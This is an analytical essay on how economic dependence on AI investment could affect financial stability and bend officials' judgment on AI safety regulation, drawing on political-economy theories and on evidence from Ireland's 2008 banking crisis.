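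The wealth effect, in which people spend less when their assets lose value, would spread the loss to shops, restaurants and their employees. In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens bases his estimate of a $10 trillion loss on the price-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's annual profit. The ratio for the American market was about 40, a level exceeded only in the dotcom bubble. He assumes that it falls to 30, a little above its average from 1989 to 2019, because share prices fall while profits stay the same.

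- Price-earnings ratio falls from 40 to 30: a 25% fall in share prices
- 25% of the $40 trillion of shares that households own: $10 trillion
- At two cents of spending per dollar: $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP

An economy that would otherwise grow a little over 2%, as the American economy did in 2025, could absorb that and still grow. But Bivens warns that it would be a heavy drag, and that the economy might not be healthy when it happened.

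He is fairly calm because of how an AI crash would compare with 2008. Relative to the size of the economy, the loss would be about half as large as the one American households suffered then. Half of the 2008 loss was in housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much for a dollar of lost housing wealth as for a dollar of lost share wealth. By the same calculation, the 2008 losses would have cut spending by between 2% and 2.6% of GDP, three or four times the effect of the AI crash he describes.

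By the same method, if all household shares fell by the 19% to 36% that *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* estimates for the S&P 500, spending would drop by about 0.5% to 0.9% of GDP. A 45% fall, the Bank of England's figure, would reduce it by about 1.2% of GDP. These are rough figures, since two cents is an average over many households and past episodes, but an official would have trouble using them to argue that a pause would cause a depression through share prices alone.

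If share prices fell, investment would be lost too. Bivens includes that lost investment and, rounding up aggressively, gets a total loss close to 1% of GDP. He thinks a sudden loss of that size could bring the economy near to recession. His calculation leaves out what would happen if borrowers couldn't repay their debts.

### How debt would spread the losses

When a company that raised its money by selling shares goes bankrupt, the shareholders lose what they put in and the damage mostly ends there. Bivens gives the dotcom companies as an example. Debt is more dangerous because a lender that loses its money may be unable to repay its own lenders. Early in 2026 Bivens saw little sign of this problem in AI, since companies still appeared to be paying for most of their investment out of profits.

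It has become harder to be relaxed about a fall in the value of AI investments. According to the Bank of England, the investment that AI companies needed outgrew their own cash flow in 2025, and their use of outside finance accelerated substantially in the first half of 2026. The Bank's stress scenario assumes that shares fall and that the extra interest companies pay over safe government debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario, about 0.8 points of it because of the fall in shares and about 1.1 because of more expensive credit. Lenders pulling back would therefore do more of the harm to Britain than shareholders feeling poorer.

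The simplest form of AI debt is the bond, a loan that investors can trade. The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve, which uses the broader category of advanced computing, counted more than $680 billion of new debt by October, about five times the figure for all of 2023. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds buy such debt. Most of the hyperscalers have very good credit ratings, so their bonds are more likely to lose some value than to go unpaid. Weaker companies are borrowing too. Excluding bonds that only replaced old debt, AI companies had issued 41% of the year's new American high-yield bonds by June. High-yield bonds carry a substantial risk of default.

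Private credit funds collect money from investors and lend it directly to companies. Their losses are harder for outsiders to track because the loans seldom trade. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Several funds open to ordinary investors have already faced heavy withdrawal requests, over worries that go well beyond AI, and some have limited withdrawals.

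A third route keeps the debt off the technology company's accounts. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion data center but doesn't want to borrow the money itself. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, often called a special purpose vehicle, which borrows the money and builds the data center. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the lenders lend because they trust it to pay the rent. The hyperscaler may also promise that the building will be worth at least $6 billion when the lease ends. If demand for AI falls short of expectations and the building is then worth only $2 billion, the hyperscaler owes the $4 billion difference, which never appeared among its debts.

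Such promises are now larger than the debts. The Fed found that seven large technology companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and another $2 trillion or more in guarantees of this kind and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Ordinary debt at the largest AI companies should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed cautions against comparing the $3 trillion directly with debt. It is the most the companies could owe over many years, and much of it would buy computing space that they want.

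The risk extends beyond the company that signs the lease. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and various private lending funds hold the riskier parts of developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and electricity utilities. That figure measures how much business the banks have with these borrowers, and they would lose only a fraction of it in a slump. But a bank might not know that two of its borrowers, such as a private fund and a utility, depend on the same data center.

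Long loans add to lenders' risk. Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings, with loans that run for more than ten years. A building that can't power or cool the newest chips may lose its tenant well before the loan ends. Chips wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings, and JP Morgan estimates that buying them may require more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Lenders who take chips as security therefore depend on the resale price of five-year-old chips. The evidence on that is mixed, because shortages have kept old chips valuable.

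### Suppliers that finance their customers

To reassure those lenders, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged as security, and often buy a stake in the customer too, according to 樊's account of the Fed's report. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back as sales, and the customer gets computers. Both companies look healthier, although no one outside the pair has yet paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

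If real demand is weak, the chipmaker's stake falls in value at the same time as the customer stops ordering, and the chipmaker has to honor its guarantees just as used chips become cheap.

Finance professors disagree about how serious this is. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls over 40 of them through its *Finance Panel*. In October 2026, it asked them whether the money invested in AI endangers the wider economy and whether the flow of money within the industry increases the danger. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* printed a few of the answers, which are more useful for their reasoning than as a measure of the balance of opinion.

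On the first question, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that there was a risk, citing the hyperscalers' large share of stock indexes, their growing debts and suppliers' funding of their own customers. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed, but thought the expected benefits made it a very good bet. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he thought the greatest dangers were events that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises.

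The sharper dispute was over supplier financing. Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed that it adds to the danger, because feedback between those who provide money and those who use it makes the industry more fragile, even if the arrangement is not necessarily inefficient. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that if chipmakers lend to chip buyers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and less reaches banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. The arrangement reminded him of Lucent and Nortel, telecom equipment makers that lent to their customers in the 1990s, but he noted that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow and its finances are much stronger than Lucent's were.

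Parker's argument works best for direct loans and investments. When Nvidia lends its own cash and the customer fails, Nvidia's shareholders take the loss. But guarantees are meant to persuade outside lenders to take part, so the more chipmakers rely on them, the more of the risk moves to the banks and funds that Parker hoped to protect. Even direct loans and investments leave pension funds exposed as shareholders, because these companies now make up so much of the index.

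Harvey's reassurance is also conditional, because Nvidia's cash flow comes largely from customers whose spending would fall in a slump, so it would shrink when the company needed it. But a company with little debt can survive a few bad years, which Lucent's customers could not. Duffie seems right that the system is more fragile, but the argument doesn't establish how large a shock would break it. The swings in November 2026 evidently did not.

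### Who answers for the losses

No official is legally responsible for the value of an American's 401(k), but savers who lose money can vote against the president or their member of Congress at the next election. A president who has taken credit for a rising market, as Trump has, is easier to blame when it falls. Losses in public pension funds take longer to cause political trouble. The fund's board has to explain them first. Governors and mayors have to budget for higher contributions years later, and they may not have been in office when the fund bought the shares.

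California's governor and legislature have to pass a balanced budget every year, so a collapse in tax revenue from share gains would force them to cut spending, raise taxes or draw on reserves within months. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, forecasts the same revenue but is not elected and does not set taxes. It has much less to lose from a gloomy forecast, so its forecasts are a good comparison for the governor's. In Norway, the finance minister answers to parliament for the wealth fund, which the central bank manages.

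In the United States, supervision of AI debt is divided by type of lender. The Federal Reserve and other federal agencies supervise the banks, state commissioners supervise the life insurers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees many of the funds. One data center can owe money to all three kinds of lender, so if the loans go bad, each supervisor could fairly say that it saw only part of the problem.

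Britain gives more of the job to one body, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whose main duty is to find and reduce systemic risks. Its members answer to Parliament in public. On 14 July, the Treasury Select Committee (2026) questioned the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, and three colleagues about the July report. But the Financial Policy Committee also has a second duty, to support the government's growth policy as long as stability comes first. In the report that warned about AI debt, it also said it was looking for ways to remove obstacles to long-term investment, and it noted that planned British data centers could help growth and, through growth, stability. It is therefore supposed to watch for risks in the financing of data centers while also helping to finance productive investment, which may include data centers.

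Most of these officials have little power over AI safety. A pension trustee or an insurance commissioner can't delay the release of a dangerous model, and a central bank can do so only indirectly, if at all. Their exposure to a crash might affect what they say about AI, but it can't do much to explain weak safety rules. The American president and the governor of California have more power over AI safety. California's governor proposes a budget that depends on share gains and also signs or vetoes the state's AI safety bills.

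## Theories of how dependence could bend official judgment

A governor whose budget rises and falls with share prices has a motive to go easy on the companies behind them. He might avoid saying things that frighten investors, hide an earlier mistake, persuade himself that the danger is small, or give in to a company whose failure would badly hurt the budget. Economists and political scientists have developed theories about all of these responses, though most had banks and factories in mind.

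### Governments need investors

Voters blame politicians for unemployment, but businesses decide how many people to hire. The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom explored this mismatch in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the reasoning. A government can't order companies to invest, so it has to attract them with tax breaks, roads and favorable laws, and it considers the effect on business in everything it does. An official who understands the job will do this without being "bribed, duped, or pressured."

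Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state with an annual output of about €74 billion. Tesla spent about €5 billion on the factory and planned to start with 12,000 workers. The state badly wanted the investment, and its economy minister spent an evening with Elon Musk and his family and tweeted photos he had taken of the site from a plane. Despite his enthusiasm, environmental checks and objections from civil society groups held up the final permit, so production started months late.

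The sociologist Fred Block explained how investors could constrain a government without trying to. *Revising state theory* (Block 1987), a collection that includes his 1977 essay on the subject, argues that officials of any party need investment because a shrinking economy makes it harder to raise taxes and borrow, and because voters turn against a government that presides over a slump. Each company invests less if the country looks unstable or if taxes or regulation seem likely to increase. Block calls the sum of these judgments business confidence. He thinks companies don't need to conspire against a reforming government, because they can paralyze it just by looking after their own profits.

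A minister might say in an interview that the government may have to license the training of large AI models. Chipmakers' shares could fall that afternoon, and a developer could postpone a data center, prompting the mayor of the town that expected it to complain to the minister. A minister who foresees this will say something blander. This makes the theory hard to test, because the main effect would be an absence of warnings.

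Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined the theory with a formal model and concluded that it is false in one sense and possibly true in another. Once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, it can divide income between workers and owners almost however it likes, and owners will keep investing. But if owners expect such a policy before it takes effect, they invest less.

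A tax on profits that owners take out of a company, but not on profits they reinvest, shows why timing matters. Suppose the tax rate is 40% and an owner has $100 of profit that could earn 10% if reinvested for a year.

| | Owner takes the money now | Owner reinvests, then takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax already in force | keeps $60 | keeps $66 ($110 less $44 tax) |
| Tax starts next year | keeps $100 | keeps $66 |

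Reinvesting still earns 10% if the tax is already in force, the same as with no tax, but loses about a third of the money if the tax starts next year. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) found in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* that even when investors can move their money abroad, stable taxes of this kind don't drive it away, but the expectation of higher taxes constrains governments.

This is only partly reassuring for AI regulation. Requiring companies to test models before release makes the investment more expensive, and banning the training of larger models removes much of the reason for it, so either could permanently reduce investment. But the point about timing probably still applies, because companies can plan around an existing rule, while two years of speeches about a possible rule leave investors uncertain. Officials who fear for investment are therefore likely to be more guarded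 about proposing new rules than about enforcing old ones.

Governments seem to respond somewhat to investors. Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* examined taxes in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Corporate taxes tended to be lower when business investment was low, especially during economic crises, but the effect was relatively small.

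According to Block, investors lose their veto during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a depression, investment is already so low that the threat to withhold it loses its force. By the same logic, a crash in AI shares should free officials to be frank about safety. But Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects a crash to discredit people who warn of catastrophic risks, because their case depends on AI progressing quickly and a crash would look like evidence that it isn't. If officials still dismissed safety risk after a crash, that wouldn't show that dependence had never influenced them, because they might have stopped believing in powerful AI.

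Leicht also describes AI companies' need for the government to relax permitting and energy rules, interpret copyright law in their favor, and buy their products. In Lindblom's account, officials can only offer businesses inducements, but officials who control permits can also turn companies down. AI investors are just one group of investors, and national accounts suggest that the economy could lose their spending without falling into recession. Their veto should therefore be weaker than the one Block describes, at least over officials who know the figures.

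### Supervisors with a reputation to protect

When a supervisor closes a failing bank, people ask why the supervisor had allowed it to operate. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modeled the resulting conflict of interest in 1993. *Bank regulation and banking stability* (Boot and Thakor, 2014) returns to how the decision to close a bank can be distorted when supervisors care about their reputations and taxpayers care about the bill.

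Suppose closing a bank today would cost taxpayers $1 billion. If the supervisor waits a year, there is a one-in-three chance that the bank recovers and costs nothing. Otherwise it costs $2 billion. Waiting costs $1.33 billion on average, so taxpayers would want the supervisor to close the bank now.

The supervisor also has a reputation to protect. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that the supervisor is skilled. Skilled supervisors approve one bad bank in ten, and unskilled ones approve three in ten. If the bank closes, the public should lower its estimate to 25%. If it stays open and people assume it is sound, they should raise their estimate to 56%. A supervisor who expects to move to a better job within the year would therefore gain from waiting to close the bank, although waiting costs taxpayers an extra $330 million on average.

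This reasoning assumes that the supervisor learns of the problem before the public does, and that the public judges supervisors by the failures it sees. Delay may also be less selfish than the reasoning implies. If closing one bank makes depositors doubt every bank the supervisor approved, they may withdraw their money from sound banks too. Keeping quiet about the bad bank could then be best for everyone. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a supervisor kept quiet to protect the banking system or to protect their own career.

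Most governments don't license AI models, so few officials have approvals to defend. Among the exceptions are the American officials who barred two Anthropic models in mid-2026 and then allowed them back, who would look foolish if either model later did serious harm. Politicians more often stake their reputations on the whole industry, as Trump did when he took credit for the stock market. A president who has promised that AI will make the country rich has a reason to put off admitting that it has made people less safe.

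The theory doesn't require much economic dependence, however. A supervisor could hide the failure of a village bank for the same reason. Dependence makes the mistake more embarrassing, but it also leads more journalists, investors and opposition politicians to look for it. An official who conceals a danger and gets caught will probably suffer more than one who admitted it early.

Boot and Thakor note that bank supervisors have gained more tools since 1993, which complicates aligning their interests with those of taxpayers. Officials who oversee AI also have options between banning a model and ignoring it. For example, they could order more tests, and nobody outside the agency would know whether they wanted the results or the delay.

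### Shared denial

Officials might also fail to report a danger because they no longer believe in it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers an economic model of how this can happen to a whole group. The model assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones, which gives them a reason to ignore bad news even though doing so leads to worse decisions. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou cites, subjects learned that they would be either buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain from it, even though they were rewarded for accuracy.

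In the model, each member of a group decides whether to put effort into a shared project. A member's payoff from it is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Each member chooses whether to make an effort (1) or not (0), and the effort itself subtracts from their payoff. The project's value, θ, is high after good news and low after bad news, and everyone receives the same news. The weight α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on their own choice, and 1 − α is the share that depends on the other members' choices. Members can accept bad news, or they can put it out of mind and carry on with the project. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect.

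In a simple example, two ministers must each decide whether to back a further expansion of AI. If both go ahead, each receives θ points, before counting effort. They had expected θ to be 10, but they receive a sound warning that it is −16. Each minister's payoff depends equally on both decisions, so every decision to go ahead lowers each minister's payoff by 8 points. A minister who goes ahead also loses 3 points to effort. Each minister's hope or dread about the outcome counts as much as the outcome itself. For simplicity, a minister who dismisses the warning feels sure that θ is 10 and that the other minister will go ahead too.

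| Other minister | This minister | Effort | Real outcome | Hope or dread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the warning | Accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the warning | Dismisses it | −3 | −8 | +10 | −1 |
| Dismisses the warning | Accepts it | 0 | −8 | −8 | −16 |
| Dismisses the warning | Dismisses it | −3 | −16 | +10 | −9 |

A minister who dismisses the warning always loses 11 points, 3 in effort and 8 in extra damage. If the other minister accepts the warning, there is nothing to dread, so dismissing it gains only 10 points of hope, less than the 11 lost. If the other minister dismisses the warning, damage is coming whatever this minister does, so dismissing it replaces 8 points of dread with 10 points of hope, a gain of 18. Each minister therefore does whatever the other does, and two governments with the same evidence could end up with opposite beliefs. Both ministers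 would be better off if both accepted the warning than if both dismissed it.

Denial spreads here because each minister's denial harms the other. Suppose instead that the project would still be worth a little after bad news, with θ at 2. Each minister would then gain 1 point from the other's misplaced enthusiasm. Accepting the news would be less unpleasant, and the gain in hope from dismissing it would fall from 10 points to 9. One minister's denial would make the other's slightly less likely.

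The ministers in this example are naive. Bénabou concentrates on people who know that they tend to ignore bad news and therefore don't fully trust their own optimism. If good news comes nine times in ten, a minister like that would still join a colleague's denial, for a total of −11.6 instead of −16. With q as the chance of good news, shared realism and shared denial can both last, for some strength of hope and dread, if:

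(1 − q) × (θ after good news − θ after bad news) < (1 − α) × (−θ after bad news)

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 and the right side is 0.5 × 16 = 8. Denial is therefore a particular danger when disasters are rare but severe and group members can't escape each other's mistakes.

Economic dependence on AI could encourage denial in two ways. It exposes officials to the consequences of each other's decisions, since a finance minister will suffer from a crash or an accident that a technology minister could have prevented. It also makes the good outcome more attractive, which makes denial more likely in Bénabou's model.

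In a hierarchy, beliefs tend to spread downward. A leader's mistakes can ruin subordinates, while subordinates' mistakes do the leader little harm, so subordinates have more reason to share the leader's denial than the leader has to share theirs. The Treasury analysts' gloomy paper on an AI bubble doesn't fit this pattern well, but the analysts had secure posts, so they had less to lose from their leaders' mistakes.

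The housing bubble provides better evidence that insiders can believe their own industry's story. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers whose business was packaging mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. These purchases suggest that the managers believed in the boom, since people who only pretend to believe don't usually spend their own money on it.

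The model is harder to apply to AI because it assumes that everyone has received the same bad news and that the news is sound. Officials hear from scientists who disagree about AI, and an official who sides with the optimists may have good reasons. In the model, the same conditions can also produce either realism or denial, so observing one or the other would not refute it. To test it, researchers would need to look for the pattern it implies, in which colleagues share the same view and those with more to lose from each other's mistakes are more likely to be in denial.

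### Companies that are too costly to lose

A company can also exploit the government's fear of a slump. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government might provide a "federal backstop" if the company's finances faltered. Sacks and Altman ruled out a bailout within days.

Leicht doubts that OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, mainly wanted a bailout. The company had more to gain from seeming likely to get one. Officials who feared its collapse would keep helping with permits, energy and access to data. Investors and foreign governments would also be more willing to sign deals with a company that Washington seemed likely to rescue. OpenAI's many partners had their own reasons to lobby for its survival. Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure, which would weaken any claim by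 Sacks that the government cared about AI and not about any one company.

A company has more power to bargain over safety rules when its failure would do more economic damage. Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but the company warns that the rule might ruin it. If the company's failure would cost the economy $50 billion, the government should drop the rule only if the rule would raise the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points. If the failure would cost $500 billion, the threshold falls to 2 points. The company knows far more about its finances than the government does, so it can easily exaggerate the risk.

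Such threats can explain lenient decisions, but they don't explain sincere optimism.

Leicht argues that the strategy may not work because governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their market value. The carmakers that the American government rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, and Lockheed, rescued in 1971, was critical to the military. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where presidential elections are rarely close. It could claim to be strategically important, but that claim would be hard to defend if it had just missed its own revenue forecasts.

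AI companies' assets would also be fairly easy to reuse. Other companies could take over the data centers and hire the engineers, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. Much of the planned spending had not yet happened when Leicht made this argument, so canceling it would not destroy anything. The argument is weaker now because large technology companies have since guaranteed or committed to many leases and purchases. New users might take over the computers, but a lender counting on the original rent could still lose money.

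Finally, AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be too. Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, had already begun to position themselves against the industry. The backlash to Friar's remark spread to OpenAI's other requests, including its proposal to extend a manufacturing tax credit to the AI supply chain, which critics also treated as a bailout.

These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would get a bailout, but weaker reasons to doubt that a government would relax safety rules. A bailout is expensive and conspicuous. If a minister quietly drops a testing requirement, it costs the Treasury nothing and few voters will notice.

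### An official with two years left

Elected officials may also neglect AI safety simply because they won't be in office long enough to benefit from it. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of GDP once. It cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the disaster would cost 20% of GDP. The expected saving each year is:

(2% − 1%) × 20% of GDP = 0.2% of GDP

The precaution costs 1% of GDP and saves about 2% over ten years, or about 1.7% if the disaster can happen only once, so it is worth buying. An official with two years left in office counts only 0.4% in savings against the 1% cost and decides against it. The official would need at least five years left to break even.

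Greater dependence on AI would not change anyone's decision about the precaution if it raised the cost of the precaution and the damage from a disaster in the same proportion. Suppose both double. The precaution now costs 2% of GDP and saves 0.4% a year. Over ten years it saves 4% and is still worth buying, and over two years it saves 0.8% and still isn't.

For dependence to create a bias, officials have to feel the extra cost of caution more than the extra cost of disaster. For example, a newly elected senator might support a precaution that costs 1% of GDP and is expected to save 1.2% over the six-year term. Greater dependence then doubles both the cost of the precaution and the damage from a disaster, which rises from 20% of GDP to 40%. If the senator feels all of the extra cost, because share prices would fall within days, but only half of the extra damage, the disaster seems to cost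 30%. The precaution then seems to save 1.8% for a cost of 2%, so the senator opposes it, although the true expected saving is 2.4%.

There is reason to think that officials feel a fall in share prices differently from an AI disaster. Barnett observes that officials who prevented a disaster would see shares fall but would never see the disaster they had prevented. But a disaster that did happen would probably end the careers of the officials in charge, however little of the national loss fell on them personally. Which prospect matters more to an official probably depends on how likely a disaster seems to occur before the next election.

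### Why a larger stake could make officials more careful

An official with more to lose should also want to know about danger sooner. Some precautions, such as pausing the training of new models, cost more as the economy comes to depend on AI. Others cost about the same regardless of the industry's size, and greater dependence makes these more worthwhile.

Suppose a monitoring program costs 0.05% of GDP a year and prevents a tenth of the expected damage from the disaster in the previous example. With a 2% chance each year of losing 20% of GDP, the program saves an average of 0.04% of GDP a year, which is less than it costs. If dependence doubles the damage to 40% of GDP, the program saves 0.08% a year and is worth funding. This holds even for an official with two years left in office, because the costs and benefits come at the same time.

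Block gives another reason to expect some care from officials. They have to think about the economy as a whole, so they take a broader view than any single company. Because a serious accident would hurt the whole industry, they may impose a rule that companies dislike. Bessent's turn toward a more active policy is consistent with this.

But people with a lot to lose sometimes avoid bad news. Bénabou cites evidence that many people refuse medical tests even when the results would be anonymous, and that far fewer investors check their portfolios on days when the market is down. In his model, worse news can shock a group out of denial, but it can also frighten a realistic group into denial if the members' fates are closely tied or they began with great faith in the project.

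Officials also worry that a frank assessment will reach the press, as the Treasury analysts' draft did. An official who wants an early warning might therefore ask for it in private and remain optimistic in public. If so, a larger economic stake in AI would improve what the government knows without making its public statements more candid.

### What each theory predicts

These theories overlap, and more than one could be true of the same official. They do differ on who should be lenient, and when.

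| Theory | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for investment | Officials who answer for growth avoid talk of new rules, but enforce existing ones | Officials speak just as freely where AI investment is large as where it is small |
| Reputation | Officials delay bad news about models or policies they approved, and their successors release it | Successors with nothing to defend wait just as long |
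| Shared denial | Private papers are as optimistic as speeches, and staff share their leader's view | Private papers are much gloomier than speeches |
| Bargaining | Companies with the most debts and partners get the most lenient treatment | Companies that could fail without much damage get the same treatment |
| Short horizons | Officials near the end of their terms reject precautions with large initial costs | Officials with secure, long-term posts reject them as often |
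| Early warning | Governments with more at stake spend more on testing and monitoring AI | Governments with more at stake spend less, or ignore the results |

A change of minister could help distinguish the effect of economic dependence from that of a minister's concern for reputation. The new minister inherits the same economy and companies but did not make the predecessor's promises. If bad news about AI comes out soon after the change, the old minister's reputation is a better explanation for the delay than economic dependence. Researchers can make similar comparisons across many more cases in statistical studies of bank supervisors.

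Governments that need AI investment would find it harder to support a proposal to slow AI down, since investors would react before any rule took effect. Their responses to such a proposal are therefore some evidence of whether dependence affects their judgment of the risk, though a government could take the risk seriously and still refuse because it gave more weight to the investment.

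## What inquiries found about officials before the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators in Ireland, Britain and the United States, and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), read officials' private papers and questioned the people who wrote them. They broadly agreed that officials had been too optimistic, but disagreed about why.

### Ireland's dependence on property

By 2007 construction employed over 13% of Irish workers, and the economist Morgan Kelly estimated that house building made up 15% of GDP, about three times the usual share. American spending on data centers and computing equipment is about 2.5% of GDP. If dependence on an industry makes officials lenient, the effect should be easy to see in Ireland.

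*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) is based on minutes, board papers, internal files and about 120 hours of interviews. Patrick Honohan became governor of the central bank in 2009, after the events he was investigating, but he wasn't neutral because he had warned about Irish credit growth in 2004.

Inquiries in Ireland found that corporation tax, stamp duties and capital gains tax together grew from about 8% of tax revenue in 1987 to 30% in 2006, then fell to 20% in 2008. Corporation tax supplied about half of the 30%, so stamp duties and capital gains tax, the two most closely tied to property sales, supplied roughly 15% of tax revenue. The government used the money to cut income tax and raise spending. It also gave tax breaks to people who built hotels, holiday cottages and multi-storey car parks. The Irish parliament's inquiry report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste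 Fiosrúcháin* (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2016), criticized ministers for making long-term spending commitments with revenue that depended on the boom.

Dependence on this revenue also weakened the officials who wanted restraint. *Misjudging Risk* (2011), the report of Ireland's Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector, says the finance department argued for slower spending growth and fewer property tax breaks. But tax revenue kept beating the department's forecasts, which made its caution look unnecessary and put the minister under pressure to spend. In 2006 the government agreed to end many of the tax breaks, but it phased them out slowly to avoid a shock to the construction sector.

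### What the Irish central bank said and knew

The central bank was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, while the Financial Regulator, a largely autonomous body inside it, supervised individual banks. The two published a joint financial stability report each year. Honohan and colleagues compared these reports with the staff's own estimates of how overpriced Irish houses were.

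| Report | Published conclusion about the banks | Staff estimates of overpricing |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Their good health was unlikely to suffer | 55–63% when compared with rents, but none in another model |
| 2006 | They were well placed to withstand pressure, though risks had grown | 67–73% when compared with rents, and about 15% in a newer model |
| 2007 | They were still well placed, and house prices would probably have a "soft landing" | None in the report, but staff calculated 33% the following April |

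The comparison with rents is crude, because low interest rates justify higher house prices. But the model that found no overpricing had a worse flaw, because it included the size of the average mortgage as a factor that justifies house prices. If banks lend more recklessly, buyers can bid more, and the resulting prices would look justified in such a model.

In 2006 the committee in charge of the report kept the 15% estimate out of the main text, although it appeared in an accompanying research paper. People who worked on the reports told investigators that senior managers didn't want the press to describe the central bank as "bearish" about property. In the 1990s the managers had warned of a housing collapse that never came, and they were afraid of being wrong again. By 2007 they were more afraid that a warning would itself set off a crash, a fear Honohan and colleagues call "frightening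 the horses".

Officials also gave some stress-test results to the banks but kept them from the public. These tests estimate how a bank would cope with heavy losses. In late 2006 officials calculated what would happen if just over 5% of loans went bad and the banks lost three quarters of the money on each. Nine of the twelve banks, with 88% of the industry's assets, would have fallen below the required minimum capital.

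This is good evidence that the published reports were more optimistic than the staff's work, but not that senior officials secretly expected the banks to fail. The Commission of Investigation found no record that the central bank had given clear confidential warnings to other parts of the government. It pointed out that fear of alarming the markets could explain public silence but not the lack of confidential warnings.

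The records are incomplete, however. The governor met the finance minister before each report came out, with no officials present, and neither institution has notes of the meetings in its files. The central bank also sent the minister a letter before each annual budget. In 2004 it wrote that Ireland was, on some estimates, building almost twice as many homes as it needed. It suggested letting the tax breaks expire but didn't tell him that the banks might collapse.

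The government's behavior in the crisis is stronger evidence of sincere belief. In September 2008 it guaranteed €365 billion of the banks' debts, almost two and a half times Ireland's annual national income, after its advisers told it that the banks were short of cash but solvent. Officials who privately thought the banks were insolvent would have had strong reason to offer a narrower guarantee. By 2010 the state expected to write off about €25 billion that it had put into two of the banks.

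The missing estimate in the 2007 report falls somewhere between sincere error and concealment. The staff already had the model, but nobody appears to have updated it until five months after the report came out, perhaps because they were busy or preferred not to know.

### Why the Irish regulator held back

The Financial Regulator knew about serious problems at two of the riskiest lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide. For years it wrote to Irish Nationwide about the lender's management, but didn't get the problems fixed. Before 2008, it penalized no bank for breaking the rules on financial soundness. It also let banks exceed a long-standing limit on lending to any one sector. The Commission of Investigation estimated that enforcing this limit would have cut the banks' risk-weighted property exposure by about €62 billion.

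In August 2005 a senior supervisor proposed making banks hold more capital against large mortgages. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. After much debate, the increase took effect in May 2006. For a €300,000 mortgage that covered the full price of a house, the bank's required core capital rose from €6,000 to €7,200. It fell to €6,750 in 2007, when Ireland adopted new European rules.

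The regulator also raised the capital requirement on speculative property loans from 4% to 6%. Honohan and colleagues use an example to show how little capital this required. Suppose a site is worth €100 million and has a three-in-four chance of rising to €120 million and a one-in-four chance of falling to €50 million. A bank lends the developer €70 million. If the price falls and the developer goes bankrupt, the bank loses €20 million, but the new rule would have required it to hold only €4.2 million of capital against the loan.

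The regulator hesitated partly out of concern for the Irish economy. The law required the regulator and the central bank to promote Ireland's financial industry, as long as this didn't endanger stability. The regulator's chair and chief executive went on tours to attract business to Dublin's international financial center. Honohan and colleagues observe that the possible loss of foreign investment seemed more immediate than a distant threat to stability. Officials also worried that strict rules would help foreign banks take customers from Irish ones, although Irish-regulated lenders held over 96% of the mortgage market.

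There is less evidence that anyone ordered the regulator to be lenient. It shelved a plan to make bank directors certify that they had followed the rules after the industry complained and the finance department asked for further talks. But none of the people Honohan and colleagues interviewed thought that bankers' political connections had discouraged action, and the investigators found no sign of corruption. They blamed a deferential style of regulation, too few staff and a reluctance to disrupt the boom.

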